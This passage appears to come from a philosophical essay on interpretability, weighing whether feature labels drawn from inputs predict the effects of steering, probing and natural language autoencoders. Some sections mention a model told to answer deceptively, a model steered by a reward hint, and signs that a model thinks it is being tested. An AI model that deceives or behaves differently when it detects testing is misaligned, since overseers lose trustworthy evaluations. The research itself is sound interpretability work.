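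Huang and colleagues also chose neurons by their activations, picking those that were active on the relevant tokens and inactive on others. Patching these neurons had much larger effects than patching those chosen by GPT-4's descriptions. In the first layer, the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The neurons' responses to inputs therefore helped to predict the results of patching, and much of the failure came from GPT-4's descriptions of those responses. The choice of unit also mattered, since the researchers found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the answer.

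### Labels drawn from outputs

An accurate description of a feature's inputs may still leave out its effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it made the model write about war. Neither observation alone would give a good label, but together they suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

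The team labelled features from their outputs in two ways. The method that needs less compute compares the feature's direction with the directions the network uses to score each possible next token. Suppose the feature's direction is (1, 0), and the directions for "war", "price" and "tree" are (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 1). Leaving out a normalisation step, the dot products are 3, 1 and −1, so the feature mostly promotes "war". The other method turns the feature up on random prompts and records which tokens' logits change most. For both methods, a language model reads the list of tokens and writes a label.

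Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these labels with ordinary ones on about 12,000 features and neurons from four language models. Each label faced two tests:

- **Inputs:** a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average.
- **Outputs:** the researchers turned up the feature and two random others, by amounts that changed the model's predictions equally. Another language model then tried to pick out which of the three sets of texts matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

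Labels taken from inputs did better than labels taken from outputs on the input test but worse on the output test, with gaps of up to 15% to 30%. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests. Even the best labels passed the output test only about 66% of the time for features of the activation that travels from layer to layer, and 45% to 50% of the time for features of a single layer's contribution to it.

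The team then compared the two kinds of labels by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar for 41 features, described different but compatible aspects for 23, and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 23, the label from outputs was more general. The team included only labels that had passed both tests, so 41% may be too high for features as a whole.

Some of the same labels also helped predict which inputs activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never been active on an earlier dataset and wrote prompts using the tokens each feature promoted or suppressed. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream but only 9% of the others. Because they tried about 1,600 prompts for each feature, this is better evidence that the features could be active than that the labels were accurate.

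*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) contrasts features that track the input with features that control the output. One feature activated strongly on the word "primary", but turning it up did not meaningfully steer the text. At high strength, the model repeated "school". Turning up another feature, which scored highly for its effect on outputs, produced fluent text on a consistent theme. The paper concludes that autoencoder features can steer a model well if researchers choose them by their effects rather than by the examples that activate them.

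Mismatches are common, perhaps because a language model's task is to predict the *next* token. For example, the feature that responds to "primary" may be useful because it makes "school" more likely to follow. The label drawn from its inputs is correct, but someone who expected the feature to make the model write "primary" would be wrong.

The dictionary may also contribute to a weak effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, the features whose activations correlated best with a behaviour were not the best ones for steering it. The paper finds that other features with similar directions often work about as well, and links this to large dictionaries splitting one feature into several. If a dictionary has split "Texas" into ten features, changing one of them may have little effect even though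 the group matters.

### Information that the model may not use

A probe raises the same problem, because its accuracy shows only that it can predict a property from the activations. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that predicts whether a statement is true in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They gave factual statements to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False".

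The team used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe down into features. If the probe's weights are w, its output on an activation is roughly the sum of fᵢ(w · dᵢ), where fᵢ is a feature's strength and dᵢ is its direction. The team ranked the features by the size of w · dᵢ, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to a small change in each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although we would expect fewer than one by chance.

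Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing random features changed 1%. Removing a matching set of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, although this set had the largest effect on the probe's own output.

The gap is partly a result of selection, because the team had picked the shared features partly for the output's sensitivity to them, so removing them was likely to have a larger effect. When the team ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The ranking for the probe also ignored fᵢ, so it could favour features that are rarely active. When Tiwari and colleagues also took the features' activations into account, the 16 features they selected changed 17.6% of the answers. As with GPT-2 XL, better information about when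 features are active improved the prediction of what they do.

It is also hard to know what to call the shared features. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 of the model's answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, without making the model more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the features carrying a signal of truth. But features that promoted the answer "True" regardless of the statement might produce the same result.

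*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested probes on six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of training and on four groups of tasks. From the first of these stages, the probes predicted the relevant property with scores of at least 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Xun then steered each model by adding the probe's direction to its activations. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, this affected the answers no more than adding random directions of the same size.

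Four of the five exceptions occurred early in training and made the answers worse. The fifth was an improvement in the largest model, and it had disappeared by the next stage. In most of these models the probe's direction never became causal, although the paper's subtitle says that representations become readable before they become causal.

The models did learn to use the information in some way. By the end of training, the 12-billion-parameter model's own answers scored 0.909 on the same scale, up from 0.524. So the probe found a direction that reveals the property but controls the answer poorly. Xun tested only one simple intervention, at one place in the network, and the measurements in the three largest models were too noisy to detect effects as small as those the study found. A smaller test on another family of models gave weaker results in the same direction. The study is therefore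 good evidence that an accurate probe isn't necessarily a useful control, but it doesn't show that the information the probe detects goes unused.

### A label that fits both sides

Labels taken from inputs do sometimes predict the effects of interventions. In the Texas swap, the researchers labelled the features before they measured the swap's effect, and the model answered as the labels would lead us to expect. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives another example, from grammar. After "the men in the park", a model should choose "are" over "is". Solinsky and Pakhomov found features for plural nouns in Pythia-70M, a very small model. When they removed these features from the activation for the noun, the model produced singular verbs.

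The features for singular nouns worked less well. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the model marks plural nouns and treats singular as the default, much as English adds an "s" to "dog" to make it plural. They report similar results for two larger models. Someone who looked only at activating examples might have expected the singular and plural features to matter equally.

The model also used only some of its plural-noun features to choose the verb. All of them could fairly be labeled "plural noun", but only those it used would justify the claim that the feature makes the verb plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov avoid this ambiguity by defining a feature's meaning by its place in the causal chain between prompt and output. Their approach gives the role claim priority over the response claim, but it leaves open what connects the prompt's words to the world.

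### Natural language autoencoders

All these methods describe a feature or direction across many inputs. A *natural language autoencoder* instead describes a single activation in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for several Claude models from two modified copies of the model they wanted to study:

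1. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
2. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to recover the original activation.

Training rewards the verbaliser and the reconstructor for a low reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns to reduce this error directly, while the verbaliser learns by trial and error to write descriptions from which the reconstructor can accurately reconstruct h.

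The team measures success by the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the autoencoder's average error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If those errors are 0.3 and 1, the share is 0.7.

This objective does not require the descriptions to be readable. In some early experiments, they turned into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The team therefore trained both copies first on summaries written by another Claude model, which was prompted to describe what a language model would use to predict the next words. They also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from this style. After the first stage, the reconstructions explained about 30% to 40% of the variance, and the full training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

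To test a description, the researchers edited it and used the result to steer the model. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original). They then added this direction to the real activation:

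h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. When α was high enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description, the model's behaviour did not change. The same replacement worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier research had found the model's plan for the rhyme.

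Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the added direction might simply have promoted the word "mouse", so they tried an edit that didn't name the new answer. They asked the model for a random odd number, but a hint in its instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference between the two versions, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction. This is better evidence that the description captured something that came before the choice of number. However, the original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it reliably on the public version of the model.

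### Identifying a state without describing its role

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, but not that the description is right about what the activation does. In their example, a description lists words that activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then adds that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The reconstructor might find the right activation from the list alone. If so, we could delete the claim about the model's decision, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as much as the edit changed the reconstruction.

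They make the same point with an example about Texas. If a reconstructor recovered only which state a phrase refers to, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" would score equally well, but only the first would help explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin. A real activation carries more information than the state's identity, so the two phrases would probably give different reconstructions. But the phrase whose reconstruction was numerically closer to the activation would still score better, whether or not it described the model's reasoning.

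This is a sound objection to treating the reconstruction score as a test of an explanation, but training could still favor true descriptions of a role. An activation may carry information about what the model will say next, so a description that mentions "rabbit" could improve the reconstruction. However, such a description scores well because it helps recover the activation, so a false description that helped equally would score just as well.

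In an earlier check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The results were noisy, and they conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak test of any one claim.

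Šekrst and Geld think these results support their argument. Whether a false claim is close to the topic should matter if the reconstructor rewards any words that bring it closer to the right activation, but not if it is sensitive to truth itself. They also note that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, although we would expect it to fall if accurate reconstruction required true descriptions. The check covered only claims about the input text, so nobody has yet tested claims about a state's role in this way.

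The team also paraphrased the descriptions, changed their order and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the verbaliser and reconstructor were probably not relying on a private code. This test does not establish whether a description is right about a state's role, because a false description could also be translated without making the reconstruction much worse.

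The rabbit edit is a better reply because the researchers checked the result against the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but say that the evidence came from the steering, not the reconstruction score. They also offer a weaker interpretation of the reward edit, in which the added direction may have worked like an instruction that even numbers are penalised. In that case, we would know that the state affects the answer, but not whether it is a *belief* about rewards.

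The problem is most serious when researchers want to know whether a model thinks it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this in the descriptions even when the model never mentioned being tested. The signs became more frequent when they steered the model towards awareness of testing, and usually less frequent when they made the test prompts more realistic. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would change in the same way.

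The two sides disagree less in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and then checking them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld propose making such checks routine by editing only the part of a description that states a role and seeing whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim about that role. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behavior matches the edited claim.

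### What this means for content

A feature labelled "Texas" might have no effect on a model's answers about Texas for several reasons. The label might be wrong about when the feature is active, as many of GPT-4's labels were. It might describe the inputs correctly but leave out what the feature promotes, as with the feature for business competition. Or the network might not use the information the feature carries.

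None of these possibilities would show that the feature has narrow content. A narrower label, such as "the large southern state around here", would lead us to expect much the same effect on the answers, so the experiment would count against it too. If the network never uses the information, the feature may not represent Texas in any sense. A botanist can learn about past rainfall from a tree's rings, but the tree doesn't use them to keep track of the rain. Such a feature would fail Harding's test of use, whatever we thought about broad and narrow content.

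When a label correctly predicts what an intervention does, that is good evidence for the feature's role. If a feature is active on text about Texas, and changing it alters the model's answers about Texas in the expected way, this supports both the response claim and the role claim. But an exact duplicate of the network on a planet where "Texas" names a different place would pass the same tests. So would a natural language autoencoder trained there on the same texts, since its verbaliser would also write "Texas" and editing that word would have the same effect.

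Someone who treats labels as glosses can easily accept a mismatch between a feature's label and the effects of intervening on it, because it means that we need a better gloss. They can also accept a match, as a case where one short phrase happens to summarise both the inputs and the effects. But if labels drawn from inputs regularly predicted the results of new interventions, they would find it harder to maintain that labels only help people follow the explanation. They would have to reply that the predictions come from the feature's correlations with text, which Egan already allows into the theory.

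Defenders of narrow content can say that a label based only on inputs describes half of a feature's role. On this view, business competition and war are two parts of one role, and a duplicate would share both. This fits the experiments well, but it makes the narrow content longer and harder to state, and its defenders must still show that it explains something that a list of the feature's inputs and effects would not.

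For an anti-individualist, a mismatch between a feature's label and the effects of intervening on it may show that the feature merely correlates with what the label names. On Shea's theory, the feature can represent something through a correlation only if the network uses that correlation. A match supports the claim that the network does use it, but evidence that the content is broad has to come from elsewhere, such as the network's history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which history helped. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned that the user was Russian. This led the team to find training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Those examples help explain why the model had such a state, although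 an individualist could reply that they changed its behaviour only by changing its weights.

The mixed reading depends most on how often labels and effects agree, because it needs labels and interventions to pick out the same parts of the network. It works well when they do, as with the plural nouns. Otherwise, even a true label doesn't help explain the output, and premise 4 is false of it. Premise 4 therefore needs to be checked for each label, and a high score on activating examples isn't enough to establish it.
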